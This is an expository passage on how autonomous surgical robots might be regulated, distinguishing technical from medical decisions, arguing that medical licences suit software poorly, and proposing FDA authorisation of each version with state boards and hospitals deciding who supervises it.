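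Under supervised autonomy, the question of whether the robot is practising medicine hardly arises, because the surgeon diagnoses the disease, recommends the operation and approves the plan, and the robot is equipment. The kind of decision the software makes matters more than how much the robot moves by itself. Choosing between two ways of spacing stitches is a technical decision, while deciding how much bowel to remove is a medical one, even if a surgeon then makes every cut by hand. A program that made that medical decision without a doctor's approval would be closer to practising medicine than a robot that sewed the whole join.

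A medical licence would suit a robot badly. A board examines a doctor once and can expect that person's general competence to last, but a software update can change a robot's abilities overnight. Suspending a robot's licence would also force every hospital in the state that used the same software to stop using it, whereas suspending a doctor's stops only one person from working. A robot also has no money to pay damages, so someone else would have to insure it.

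It would be more practical for the FDA to authorise each version of the robot for a stated operating domain, and for state boards and hospitals to decide who may supervise it. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025, is a possible model. It would allow AI to prescribe drugs only if the state had authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. A similar rule for surgery would give each state a veto over robots that make medical decisions, but hospitals in neighbouring states might have to use the same robot under different rules.
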